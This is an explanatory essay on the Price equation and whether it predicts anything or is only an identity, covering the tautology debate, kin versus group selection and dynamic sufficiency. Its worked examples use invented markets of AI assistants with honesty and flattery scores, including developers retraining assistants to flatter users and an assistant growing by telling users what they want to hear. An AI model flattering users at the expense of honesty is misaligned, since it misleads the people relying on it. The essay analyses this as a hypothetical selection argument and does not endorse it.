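# Whether the Price equation predicts anything or is only an accounting identity

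## What the Price equation says and how it is derived

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary theory that splits the difference in a trait's average value between two populations, usually an earlier and a later one, into two parts. The first part arises because some members of the earlier population contribute more than others to the later one, and the second because successors differ from the members they descend from. Biologists use the equation mostly to reason about natural selection, but its terms are not specific to genes or organisms. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) lists applications in epidemiology, community ecology, cosmology and information theory.

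The Price equation is an identity, meaning that it holds for all possible data because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Critics conclude that it cannot predict anything. Defenders reply that it defines selection and shows where causal assumptions have to enter. The dispute also bears on the argument that market competition will favour less scrupulous AI systems and so erode the values of AI systems in general. That is a claim about selection acting on an average, and how much the Price equation supports it depends on what the equation contains.

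### Price and his two papers

George R. Price (1922–1975) was a chemist on the Manhattan Project and at Bell Laboratories, a science journalist and a computing specialist at IBM before he took up evolutionary theory at the Galton Laboratory in London. Price (1970) announced a new mathematical treatment of selection in general in *Selection and Covariance*, a two-page note in *Nature*, and applied it to genes, taking the frequency of a gene in each individual as the trait. He also gave an example that involved no reproduction. If the chance of passing a course depends on IQ, and the course does not change IQ, the same formula gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start and the students who finish.

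A second paper, *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics* (1972), replaced gene frequency with any measurable property. It also showed how to apply the equation again inside its own second term, which separates selection between groups from selection within them. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, finds the 1972 presentation of the general form rather cryptic and reports that nobody developed its more abstract side until 1995. That year, two decades after Price's death, his manuscript from about 1971 appeared as *The Nature of Selection*. In it, Price (1995) argued for a single mathematical theory, along the lines of communication theory, that would cover chemical, sociological, genetical and every other kind of selection.

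Alan Robertson and C. C. Li had both published expressions similar to the equation's covariance term in the 1960s. Price did not present the equation as a forecasting tool. In a passage of the 1972 paper that Frank quotes, he wrote that he meant the mathematics mainly for deriving general relations and clarifying how selection works, not for numerical calculation.

### The ingredients

Each member i of a population has a share qᵢ of the whole, and the shares add up to one. The members could be deer with equal shares or products with unequal shares of a market. Each member also has a trait value zᵢ, which can be any measurable number, such as antler length or an honesty score.

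The average of the trait, written z̄ or E(z), multiplies each value by its member's share and adds up the results. The variance, Var(z), measures spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean. Covariance measures how far two quantities go together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − E(w)E(z)

The covariance is positive if members with high w tend to have high z, and negative if they tend to have low z. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities from a sample, but in the Price equation they are exact sums over the members of the population. The equation therefore involves no sampling error and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

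A member's fitness, wᵢ, is how much it contributes to the next population. For a deer it might be the number of surviving offspring, and for a product it is the factor by which its use grows.

The last ingredient is a mapping that assigns every successor in the later population to a parent in the earlier one. Gardner gives each successor exactly one parent, and handles sexual reproduction by counting successful gametes instead of offspring. Frank also allows fractional assignments, so that a successor with two parents counts partly towards each. Either way, successors carry their parent's label, whatever their own traits. The new share qᵢ′ is therefore the share of the later population that *descends from* member i, which may differ a good deal from the share that *resembles* member i.

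### The derivation

The derivation follows Gardner, with slightly different notation. Let zᵢ′ be the average trait value among the successors of member i, and let Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ be its difference from the parent's value. Define relative fitness as uᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, the factor by which the share of line i grows. Since the new shares add up to one, the average of u is Σqᵢuᵢ = Σqᵢ′ = 1.

By the definition of an average, the change in the mean is

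Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

The definition of relative fitness allows qᵢuᵢ in place of qᵢ′, and the definition of Δzᵢ allows zᵢ + Δzᵢ in place of zᵢ′:

Δz̄ = Σqᵢuᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ

Multiplying out the bracket uses ordinary algebra and no new information:

Δz̄ = Σqᵢuᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ + ΣqᵢuᵢΔzᵢ

Each sum is an average by definition. The middle one is E(z), and because E(u) = 1, multiplying it by E(u) changes nothing:

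Δz̄ = E(uz) − E(u)E(z) + E(uΔz)

The first two terms are the definition of a covariance, which gives the Price equation in relative fitness:

Δz̄ = Cov(u, z) + E(uΔz)

The derivation requires no assumptions about how inheritance works, why some members do better than others, or whether the trait is related to their success.

Growth factors are usually easier to come by than ratios of shares. A line's new share is its old share times its own growth, divided by the growth of the whole: qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. So uᵢ = wᵢ/w̄, and substituting that gives the equation in absolute fitness:

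Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Many authors multiply both sides by w̄ and write w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first part, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is the selection term. The second, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the transmission term. It covers more than its name suggests, because it includes everything the covariance leaves out, such as mutation, learning, a change of diet and, in Frank's account, lightning strikes. Its average gives more weight to members with more successors, and a member with none contributes nothing.

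A third form goes back to the 1970 note. Plot fitness against the trait and draw the least-squares line, the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope, β, equals Cov(w, z)/Var(z), again by definition. The selection term is therefore

β × Var(z)/w̄

or simply slope times variance if one works in relative fitness. Gardner sees Darwin's own argument in this product: selection needs variation in a trait, and it needs the variation to go along with fitness. If either factor is zero, so is the term. He also corrects a common misreading, that the straight line commits the equation to a linear world. The points can lie on a curve or scatter all over the plot, and slope times variance still gives the selection term exactly.

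There is an even shorter route. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, starts from the fact that when two numbers b and x both change, their product changes by bΔx + x′Δb, where x′ is the new value of x. An average is a sum of products of shares and trait values, so its change is

Δz̄ = Σ(Δqᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(Δzᵢ)

The selection term is the change in population shares, weighted by the old trait values, and the transmission term is the change in trait values, weighted by the new shares. Demographers have long used the same algebra to compare death rates. Part of the gap between two countries comes from one having a larger share of old people, and the rest from people of the same age dying at different rates.

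### Three AI assistants

Suppose three AI assistants, A, B and C, make up a market. Each has an honesty score between 0 and 1, and over one period its use grows by the factor below. The numbers are invented.

| Assistant | Share before | Honesty score | Growth factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.246 |

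Mean honesty is initially 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.670. Mean fitness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.14, so the market grows by 14 per cent. The average of fitness times honesty is 0.722. The covariance is therefore 0.722 − 1.14 × 0.670 = −0.0418, and dividing by 1.14 gives a selection term of −0.037. If each assistant keeps its score, the transmission term is zero and mean honesty falls to 0.633. Weighting the old scores by the new shares necessarily gives the same figure.

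Average honesty fell because use of A held steady while use of the other assistants grew. No assistant became less honest or lost any use. Gardner makes the general point about biology. Different growth rates are enough for natural selection, and the struggle over limited resources that people often treat as essential to it appears nowhere in the equation.

Now suppose that the developers retrain all three assistants during the period, and that retraining raises every successor's score by 0.05. The growth factors stay the same, so the selection term is still −0.037, but the transmission term is now +0.05. Mean honesty rises by 0.013, to 0.683. A negative selection term therefore does not determine whether the mean rises or falls. Anyone who argues from "the market rewards dishonesty" to "AI systems will become less honest" also needs a claim about the size of the transmission term.

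When retraining reaches only some assistants, the total change can be split between selection and transmission in two ways that give different values. If A's score rises by 0.10 and B's and C's stay the same, the transmission term weights A's gain by A's new share, which gives +0.044, and the total change is +0.007. It is equally valid to weight the gain by A's old share, which gives +0.050, and take the covariance of fitness with the new scores instead of the old ones, which gives −0.043. The total is the same. Frank derives this alternative and considers it suited to processes such as mutation that work independently of fitness, while the standard form is useful because it avoids counting changes in members that leave no successors. The data determine the total change, but the amount attributed to selection depends partly on which split is used.

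The slope form gives the same result. The variance of the honesty scores is 0.0721 and the slope of growth on honesty is −0.580, so the selection term is −0.580 × 0.0721/1.14, or −0.037 again. The slope does not fully separate the pressure the market exerts from the makeup of the population, because the line is fitted to the present population and shifts when the shares shift. If the three assistants had equal shares and nothing else changed, the slope would move from −0.580 to −0.568. Price seems to have wanted such a separation and found it lacking in his equation. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a history that draws on the recollections of early workers, reports that he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in August 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population.

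The mapping needs a parent for every successor, which is a limit in markets because a brand-new product may have none. Frank gives a simplified version of a fix by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, which adds a third term for newcomers. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the later population, the two usual terms are multiplied by 1 − p, and the third term is p times the amount by which the newcomers' average trait differs from the old mean. If a fourth assistant with an honesty score of 0.5 enters and ends the period with a tenth of the market, and nobody retrains anything, the change in mean honesty is 0.9 × (−0.037) + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.670), or −0.050, which brings the mean to 0.620.

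The other limit is that an average can stay the same while the population changes a great deal. For example, three products might start with equal shares and scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the middle one grows fastest and the outer two grow at the same rate, the covariance is zero and the mean stays at 0.5, even though the middle product is gaining share from the other two. The equation shows this change only if it is applied to a different trait, such as the squared distance of each score from 0.5.

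### Four meanings of "predict"

Did the Price equation predict the fall from 0.670 to 0.633? People who argue about this often have different things in mind.

Some people mean that the equation describes a change after it has happened. An analyst has records of both periods, including which successor came from which parent, and uses them to calculate the growth factors and changes in score. The equation then splits the observed change into its two terms. It cannot fail to do this, because a different outcome would have given different growth factors or changes in score, and the two terms would have differed to match. This is not a prediction in the ordinary sense, though the split may still be new information to someone who had seen only the two averages.

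The equation can also be used to calculate one step ahead. If the analyst knows the growth factors and the effect of retraining beforehand, perhaps from signed contracts, the same arithmetic gives next period's mean honesty before the period begins. Frank says that most applications of the equation work in this direction and yield predictions, given their assumptions. Gardner says that the equation makes no substantive prediction, which would take a more mechanistic model. The two statements are compatible. The figure of 0.633 can turn out wrong, but the error would then be in the growth factors, which the analyst supplied independently of the equation.

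Realised growth factors include the effects of luck, such as a rival's outage in a busy week. Gardner gives a version of the equation in which fitness is an expectation over all the ways the next population might turn out, so chance no longer enters the selection term. But expected fitness does not appear in any record, so somebody has to estimate it from a model.

Forecasting over many steps also requires a rule for how fitness changes from one period to the next, which is part of what modellers call dynamic sufficiency. If the growth factors of the three assistants stay the same for a second period, and nobody retrains them, mean honesty falls again, to 0.595. If A's developer cuts its price and all three assistants then grow at the same rate, mean honesty stays at 0.633. Both cases have the same first step and the same selection term, and the Price equation is true in both, so the equation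 alone can't be used to choose between them.

The last meaning, and probably the one that matters most for policy, is the effect of an intervention. Suppose that a regulator makes C's developer raise its honesty score from 0.2 to 0.6 before the period starts. If C was growing quickly because it told users what they wanted to hear, its growth factor might drop to 1.2, like B's, and its share would end at 21.8 per cent. If C was growing quickly because it was cheap, and its honesty had nothing to do with it, its growth factor would stay at 1.4 and its share would end at 24.6 per cent, as it would have without the regulator. The original table is consistent with both explanations. Frank argues that the algebra only describes a change, and that causes come in when someone specifies a "what if" and decides what to hold fixed in it. For C, deciding whether the growth factor would have stayed at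 1.4 requires evidence about why people use it.

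## The charge of tautology and the replies

Both sides accept that the growth factors have to come from outside the equation. Critics complain that the equation adds nothing once somebody has supplied them, and that people who write it down often think they have explained something when they haven't.

### The objection

In *SuperCooperators* (2011), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield call the Price equation "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", meaning that it is true whatever the facts are. In a passage that Frank quotes in his 2012 article, they warn that biologists who use it instead of an actual model can come to believe that they have built one. *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point with a football joke, which Frank also reports. The Dutch player Johan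 Cruyff said that the secret of success is to score one goal more than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help you decide how to play.

The reasoning behind the joke is that the Price equation holds whatever a biologist assumes, so any conclusion derived from the assumptions plus the equation already follows from the assumptions alone. If the biologist has made no assumptions, the conclusion is compatible with all possible data, and no experiment can count for or against it.

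In that form, the objection proves too much. It applies to every theorem of algebra, and theorems are useful even though their premises already fix their conclusions. The economist Matthijs van Veelen gives a better version in a written debate that Bourrat, Godsoe and colleagues (2023) published as *What is the price of using the Price equation in ecology?* He argues that there are endless ways to split a change into parts that add up, so the parts must also mean something. A split that is true by definition can be general or meaningful, but not both, because the parts get their meaning from assumptions about how the system works.

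The example in which only assistant A is retrained illustrates his worry. The selection term was −0.037 under one valid split and −0.043 under another. Knowing how retraining and growth affect each other in this market may give someone a good reason to prefer one of the figures. Without that knowledge, two people could argue indefinitely about which figure is the real effect of selection, because both splits give the right total.

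In *On the use of the Price equation* (2005), van Veelen argued that much of the trouble comes from confusing two kinds of question. The first belongs to probability modelling and asks what data to expect under given assumptions, such as how much mean honesty should change if honesty slows growth by a certain amount and the rest is chance. The second belongs to statistical inference and asks how well the data support an assumption, such as whether last year's growth figures are good evidence that honesty slows growth. Putting the three assistants' growth factors into the Price equation gives a selection term of −0.037, which answers neither question.

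If honesty had nothing to do with growth, and chance assigned the factors 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 to the three assistants, there would be six possible assignments. Three give a negative selection term and three give a positive one. The assignment in the original table is one of the six, so chance alone would produce its selection term of −0.037 one time in six. A statistician would want data on many more assistants before concluding anything about whether honesty affects growth.

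Van Veelen complains that words such as "covariance" and "regression coefficient" give the equation credibility by associating it with statistics. Frank answers that a covariance over a whole population is legitimate, and that Price said in 1972 that he meant it that way. Frank is right about the definition, but an exact covariance can still be the result of chance, and the statistical vocabulary makes this easy to miss.

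### Selection by definition

A fair way to test the replies is to ask what someone can do with the equation that they could not do without it.

Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing, but he denies that this makes it empty. He points out that whether the football answer is vacuous depends on who is asking. A child learning the game who wants to know how a team wins needs that answer. Gardner thinks that the Price equation similarly defines selection, so that biologists know what they are arguing about. A particular model can contain an example of selection but can't define it, because the model's assumptions hold only in some cases and the definition has to cover them all.

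Applying Gardner's definition requires naming four things. Here the units of selection are the assistants, the arena is the market, the character is honesty and the target is growth in use. The target has to be a growth factor that turns old shares into new ones, so a covariance between honesty and price, for example, would not count as selection.

Suppose that all three developers notice that flattery sells, and retrain their assistants to flatter users at the expense of honesty. Use of all three then grows at the same rate, and mean honesty falls. A journalist might well write that the market had selected for dishonesty. By Gardner's definition it had not, because no assistant gained share from another and the whole fall is in the transmission term. A regulator who responded by protecting the honest assistant's market share would be trying to prevent a loss that was not happening.

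A careful person could reach the same conclusion in words, but the equation adds a guarantee that selection and transmission, defined this way, account for the whole change, with nothing counted twice. As evidence that people need this help, Gardner points to the first half of the twentieth century, when many biologists explained traits as being "for the good of the species" and believed that they were applying Darwin's theory.

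One problem with the definition is that it counts luck as selection. Baravalle and Luque (2022), in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, note that the covariance term includes drift, meaning chance differences in who reproduces. Gardner's version uses expected fitness to remove drift, which brings it closer to what most people mean by selection, but it needs a model and can't be applied to data alone.

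### Abstract theory and concrete models

Frank has called the Price equation a mathematical tautology since a 1995 article, and as far as he knows he was the first to do so. In that article he asked what problems the equation can solve that other methods cannot, and he answered that there are none, because the equation is only a set of notational conventions.

He is enthusiastic about it anyway, because much useful mathematics consists of writing the same thing in another form. His examples are the Laplace transform, which rewrites an expression without losing information, and the analysis of variance, which splits a total variance into components. Such rewriting is valuable if it makes later derivations easier or reveals relations that were hard to see.

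Frank says critics confuse abstract theory like the Price equation with concrete models of how a particular population changes. Two methods that start from the same assumptions must give the same forecasts, so with the assumptions of population genetics added, the Price equation forecasts exactly as far ahead as population genetics does. Van Veelen and colleagues don't disagree. They write that only a model, not an identity, can be dynamically sufficient or insufficient. Frank reprints their passage alongside his own from 1995, which makes nearly the same argument, and objects that they cite him for the opposite view.

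This reply addresses the idea that the equation is a failed model. It is a weaker answer to Nowak and Highfield, who warned about people who write down the equation and skip the model. Frank himself accepts that the equation is the wrong tool for many problems and that its usefulness is partly subjective. It didn't help John Maynard Smith, who worked with Price on the game theory of animal conflict. Van Veelen recalls a video in which Maynard Smith declines to explain Price's theorem because he doesn't understand it.

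### Unifying separate results

Other defenders value the equation for giving different fields a common language. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat takes this view in the ecology debate, where he distinguishes understanding from prediction and claims only that the equation helps with the first. William Godsoe, an ecologist, compares the equation to the formula for the change in a population's size, which is its size tomorrow minus its size today. That formula is also true by definition, requires no assumptions and predicts nothing, yet nobody calls it meaningless. The comparison shows that a formula can be true by definition and still be useful, even if it doesn't provide a theory of population growth.

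Baravalle and Luque concede that the Price equation alone carries no causal information, but they say the same of Newton's second law, which has little content until a physicist specifies the forces. They regard both as guiding principles, which give researchers a scheme to fill in. *The Value of Price* makes a more modest comparison, with Galileo's kinematics, which describes how bodies move without saying why. This comparison probably fits better, because Newton's law has a place for forces, whereas the terms of the Price equation record differences in growth and changes in traits, whatever produced them.

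Baravalle and Luque also describe how a researcher who has identified some of the forces behind a change can use the equation to form hypotheses about the rest. When the developers retrained all three assistants, mean honesty rose despite a negative selection term. An analyst who didn't know about the retraining could tell from this to look for something that had raised the successors' scores, and by how much. The analyst would only have to subtract the selection term from the change in mean honesty, but would need the equation to know which quantities to subtract.

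### Kin selection and group selection

The defenders' best case is a dispute about altruism, which in biology means behaviour that lowers an individual's own reproductive success and raises that of others. It is hard to see how natural selection could favour it, and biologists argued for decades over which of two explanations was right. In kin selection, altruism spreads because it benefits relatives, who tend to carry copies of the same genes. In group selection, it spreads because groups with more altruists do better than groups with fewer.

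The Price equation can be applied to an invented population of twenty animals that live in pairs. In four pairs both animals help each other, in two only one helps, and in four neither does. The trait z is 1 for a helper and 0 for a non-helper, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. Every animal has a baseline fitness of 1. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.3.

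The kin-selection description uses multiple regression to split the slope of fitness on the trait. One part is the effect of an animal's own behaviour on its fitness, which is −c, or −0.1. The other is the effect of its partner's behaviour, b = 0.3, multiplied by relatedness, r, which measures how far partners resemble each other. Eight of the ten helpers have a helping partner, but only two of the ten non-helpers do, so r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The slope is therefore

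−c + rb = −0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.08

Selection favours helping if rb is greater than c, which is W. D. Hamilton's rule. Multiplying the slope by the variance gives a covariance of 0.020.

The group-selection description splits the same covariance into a part between pairs and a part within them. The first is the covariance between a pair's average fitness and its average helping. Average fitness is 1.2 in pairs of helpers, 1.1 in mixed pairs and 1.0 in pairs of non-helpers, so this covariance is +0.040. The second is the average of the covariances within each pair. These are zero except in the two mixed pairs, where the helper's fitness is 0.9 and its partner's is 1.3. The average over all ten pairs is −0.020.

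| Description | Part against helping | Part in favour | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | −0.025 (cost to the helper) | +0.045 (help from partners) | 0.020 |
| Group selection | −0.020 (within pairs) | +0.040 (between pairs) | 0.020 |

Mean fitness is 1.1, so the selection term is 0.020/1.1, or 0.018, on either description. If offspring copy their parents, the share of helpers rises from 50 to 51.8 per cent.

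The algebra works for any population, so no measurement of the change in helping could show that kin selection caused it and group selection did not. Gardner concludes that the long debate was largely about nothing. Models of particular species could show only that the two descriptions agree for those species. Proving that they agree for all species requires starting from something that holds in all of them. Frank is right that the proof can be written in other ways, but any version would have to rest on an identity as general as Price's.

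The share of helpers in the next generation depends on how the offspring pair up. If they pair as their parents did, r stays at 0.6 and helpers rise again, to 53.6 per cent. If they pair at random, r is zero, only the fitness lost by helping remains, and helpers fall to 49.6 per cent. Both descriptions are true in both cases, so a biologist has to find out how the animals meet their partners to know which case will occur.

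Van Veelen and colleagues go further and reject the claim that any model of group selection can be recast in terms of inclusive fitness, a form of kin-selection accounting that credits individuals with their effects on others. Their target is a 1992 article by David Queller, which biologists often cite for this claim. Queller derived his result with the Price equation. Van Veelen and colleagues tested the result on one simple model and found that it didn't hold.

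In *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness* (2014), van Veelen, Luo and Simon report that inclusive fitness always predicts correctly in their models only if the definition of relatedness changes whenever the parameters do, which leaves relatedness with no stable meaning. They also solve a partial differential equation to find the path group selection takes over time, and show that inclusive fitness can't be used to find it. In the subtitle of *The group selection-inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), van Veelen calls that claim "not true and not relevant".

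An identity can't have counterexamples, and the two rows of the table will always have the same total. But people also use "equivalence" for the stronger claim that, in any model of group selection, one can treat relatedness, cost and benefit as fixed features of the situation and predict the direction of selection. That works for the twenty animals because helping always has a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.3. If two helpers achieved more together than separately, one could still calculate b and c by regression, but their values would generally change as helpers became more or less common. The stronger claim therefore needs assumptions that are not in the algebra. Van Veelen and colleagues make the same point when they say that adding assumptions, or stating the implicit ones, can typically repair incorrect results from the Price equation.

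### What is still in dispute

None of these writers thinks that the equation alone predicts anything. Bourrat says that anyone who uses it for prediction has made implicit assumptions about how the population changes, which is also van Veelen's complaint. They disagree about whether a definition of this kind has scientific value. Bourrat thinks the critics expect a dynamical model that data could refute, but that science also has room for principles that connect one result with another. Van Veelen replies that the question is simply whether a calculation gives a correct answer with a clear meaning. He has made this point repeatedly, most recently in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025).

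The case of kin and group selection partly supports the defenders, because the derivation usefully showed that measuring the change could not settle a question biologists had spent decades on. The case also partly supports van Veelen, since the derivation gave no information about actual animals and people were wrong to read it as a prediction about every model.

The editors of the ecology debate, who were new to the argument, were surprised at how divided their field was. They asked anyone who splits a change into parts to at least relate the parts to a null model, which specifies how large each part would be if nothing of interest were happening. The six random deals of growth factors are a small null model of this kind, and producing them required an assumption about luck.

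## What must be added to get a forecast

Price claimed that his equation described evolutionary change completely and under all conditions. According to Karev's *On mathematical theory of selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out in 1974 that this can't be right, because nobody can use the equation alone to follow a trait forward in time.

A model is dynamically sufficient if the current values of its variables are enough to compute their values at the next step, and so at every later one. A savings account with a fixed interest rate is an example, since this year's balance determines next year's. The Price equation uses a covariance to calculate the change in a mean. To calculate the next change, the analyst needs a new covariance, which cannot be computed from the new mean alone.

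### Why the mean is not enough

Knowing exactly how fitness depends on the trait does not solve the problem. Suppose that in two markets, use of an assistant with honesty score z always changes by a factor of 1.6 − z, and every assistant keeps its score. In market X, half of use goes to assistants that score 0.4 and half to those that score 0.8. In market Y, a fifth goes to assistants that score 0.2 and the rest to those that score 0.7.

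| | Market X | Market Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean honesty at the start | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Variance at the start | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Mean after one period | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| Variance after one period | 0.0384 | 0.0504 |
| Mean after two periods | 0.523 | 0.512 |
| Mean after ten periods | 0.407 | 0.223 |

The two markets have the same mean, variance and fitness model, so their means change by the same amount in the first step. The second steps differ because the variances now differ. After ten periods the means are far apart, because only market Y contained a very dishonest assistant.

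The Price equation can be used to find the missing information. If fitness is a straight line in the trait with slope b, the covariance is b × Var(z), so the next step depends on the new variance. Variance is itself an average, of squared distance from the mean, and the equation applies to it as to any other average. With a correction for the fact that the mean has moved, the change in variance is

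ΔVar(z) = b × μ₃/w̄ − (Δz̄)²

where μ₃ is the third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean. It measures how lopsided the population is. In market X it is zero, and in market Y it is −0.012. Since b is −1, the lopsidedness adds 0.012 to the variance of market Y and nothing to that of market X. One period later the analyst needs the new μ₃, which depends on the average fourth power, and so on upwards.

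The chain has a neater form if fitness rises exponentially with the trait, so that w = e^(sz) for some constant s. After t periods, selection has multiplied the share of each type by e^(stz), apart from a common factor that makes the shares add up to one. Now take the function M(λ) = E(e^(λz)), called the moment generating function because its derivatives at λ = 0 are the averages of z, z², z³ and so on. Multiplying the shares by e^(stz) only shifts this function along:

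M_t(λ) = M₀(λ + st)/M₀(st)

This is a special case of a lemma that Karev, in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, proves for many traits at once. The derivatives of the logarithm of M at λ = 0 are the cumulants, written κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is μ₃. Taking logarithms of the lemma and differentiating with respect to time, treated as continuous, gives

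dκ₁/dt = sκ₂, dκ₂/dt = sκ₃, dκ₃/dt = sκ₄, …

The rate of change of each cumulant is s times the next one, so the last equation in any finite set always depends on a cumulant that the set doesn't determine. A closure is an added assumption that ends this chain of equations.

### Assumptions that close the chain

The easiest closure is to allow only two types. If honest assistants have z = 1, the others have z = 0, and the honest ones hold a share p, then the mean is p, the variance is p(1 − p), and p also determines every higher moment. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, notes that one can then repeat the calculation indefinitely without further simplification, provided one knows the fitness of each type. With more types, another assumption must tie the distribution to the mean. Geneticists often use the Hardy–Weinberg rule, which gives genotype frequencies from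 gene frequencies under random mating. Rice agrees with Frank that the standard models of population genetics are dynamically sufficient only because they contain such assumptions.

For a trait that varies continuously, the usual closure is to assume a normal distribution with constant variance. All cumulants of a normal distribution after the second are zero, so under exponential fitness the variance never changes and the mean moves by s × Var(z) every period. This assumption is often reasonable for a trait such as body weight, which depends on many genes with small effects. In an example from LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, the average individual carries 100 gene variants that increase the trait, and the average survivor of selection carries 108. The next generation starts at 108 with nearly as much variation as before, so selection can raise the average by a similar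 amount again.

It is a poor assumption for a score that must stay between 0 and 1. The three assistants in the original example had a mean honesty of 0.670 and a variance of 0.0721. A normal distribution with those values would start with about 11 per cent of the market above the maximum score. If s is −0.5, mean honesty falls by 0.036 every period and drops below zero in the nineteenth. The constant variance becomes impossible even earlier, because the variance of such a score can't exceed z̄(1 − z̄). The variance therefore has to shrink as the mean approaches either end, which slows selection.

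Karev, who did this work at the US National Institutes of Health, avoids guessing the shape of later distributions by starting from the whole of the first one. If each type's fitness stays constant, its share after t periods is proportional to its original share times wᵗ. The mean of any trait that types pass on unchanged is therefore

E_t(z) = E₀(zwᵗ)/E₀(wᵗ)

where both averages on the right use only the starting shares. If fitness changes over time in a known way, the product of the growth factors so far replaces wᵗ. If fitness depends on the current state of the population, such as its size or the average of some trait, the analyst has to calculate that state one period at a time, but the original distribution and the fitness model still determine the result.

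The method also works for bounded scores. Suppose that an assistant's growth is proportional to a flattery score between 0 and 1, and that the scores initially follow a beta distribution, a family of curves on that interval, with parameters 2 and 4. One of Karev's results implies that the distribution stays in the beta family and its first parameter rises by one each period. Mean flattery after t periods is therefore (2 + t)/(6 + t). It starts at 0.333 and reaches 0.75 after ten periods and 0.85 after twenty. The increase per period shrinks from 0.095 in the first period to 0.006 in the twentieth.

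Karev's other cases show how much the starting distribution matters. When the trait is fitness itself, mean fitness rises linearly forever if the trait follows a gamma distribution, rises exponentially if it follows a log-normal distribution, and levels off at the trait's upper limit if it has one. Another case is truncation selection, in which every type on one side of a threshold has the same fitness and every type on the other side has none. For example, a regulator might ban assistants that score below 0.5. This would remove assistant C and raise mean honesty from 0.670 to 0.788 if A and B grew equally. The selection term would be zero in the next period, because no difference in growth would remain. Extending the first step in a straight line would wrongly predict a mean above 1 after two more periods.

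Karev says earlier theory could predict only the first step and the situation "at infinity". The Price equation gives the first step. The long-run result, which goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is that if the population settles down, only the types with the highest average growth remain. Karev's formulas cover the time in between, but they require a lot of information. For example, a type that starts with a thousandth of the market and grows by a factor of 1.5 per period, while the other types don't grow, holds more than half of the market after eighteen periods, yet an initial survey of a few hundred users could easily miss it. The formulas also assume that selection acts only on types already present, so they don't account for a product launched in period five.

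Karev writes that the Price equation "is not necessary" once someone can compute the whole distribution at every moment.

### Two futures with the same first step

A forecast requires a fitness model, even when the description of the population is complete. Suppose a market has only two types of assistant and the honest type holds a share p = 0.8, which fully describes the population. In the current period, use of the honest assistants stays level (a growth factor of 1.0) and use of the others grows by a factor of 1.1. Mean fitness is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.02, and the covariance of fitness and honesty is 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.0 − 1.1) = −0.016. The selection term is −0.016/1.02, or −0.0157, so p falls to 0.784.

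One way to get a forecast is to assume that the growth factors stay the same. The ratio of honest to other use then shrinks by a factor of 1.1 every period. It starts at 4 to 1 and is about 0.6 to 1 after twenty periods, so p is then 0.37. If the assumption continues to hold, p tends to zero.

Another way is to assume frequency dependence, meaning that honest assistants grow faster when they are scarce, perhaps because businesses that need reliable answers then compete for the few available. Suppose the honest growth factor is 1.4 − 0.5p and the other factor is still 1.1. At p = 0.8 the formula gives exactly 1.0, so the first step is the same as before. As p falls, the number of honest assistants starts to grow, and at p = 0.6 their factor equals their rivals' 1.1, so p stops falling.

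| Periods from now | Share of honest assistants, constant growth factors | Share of honest assistants, frequency dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 0.713 | 0.728 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.677 |
| 20 | 0.373 | 0.625 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.6 |

A policy-maker would care a great deal whether honest assistants disappear or keep most of the market, but even with perfect data, the two models' predictions differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point after two periods. Comparing places where honest assistants have different market shares would probably show which model is right sooner than waiting would. In a region where they hold 30 per cent, the second model gives them a growth factor of 1.25, while the first still gives 1.0. Anyone who models selection among AI systems has to choose a rule of this kind, and extending the current trend amounts to choosing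 the first.

In the second future, the growth disadvantage of honest assistants falls from 0.1 in the first period to 0.092 in the second and eventually to zero. The model is still dynamically sufficient, because p determines the disadvantage and the disadvantage determines the next p. *Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, dynamic sufficiency* (2018) warns that people easily confuse such change with dynamic insufficiency. It also treats the need for higher moments as a separate matter from both. The example supports this, since two types need no higher moments whichever rule is true.

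### Expected fitness is not enough either

All these calculations treat next period's growth factors as known, but those factors are random until the period ends, so Rice describes the Price equation as exact only in hindsight. The natural remedy is to replace each member's actual fitness in the equation with its expected fitness. Price seems to have done this himself in his example of students whose chance of passing a course depends on IQ.

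Rice shows that replacing fitnesses with their expected values gives the wrong answer on average. A member's share of the next population depends on its own fitness divided by mean fitness. Both are random, and the mean includes the member's own fitness, so the average of this ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

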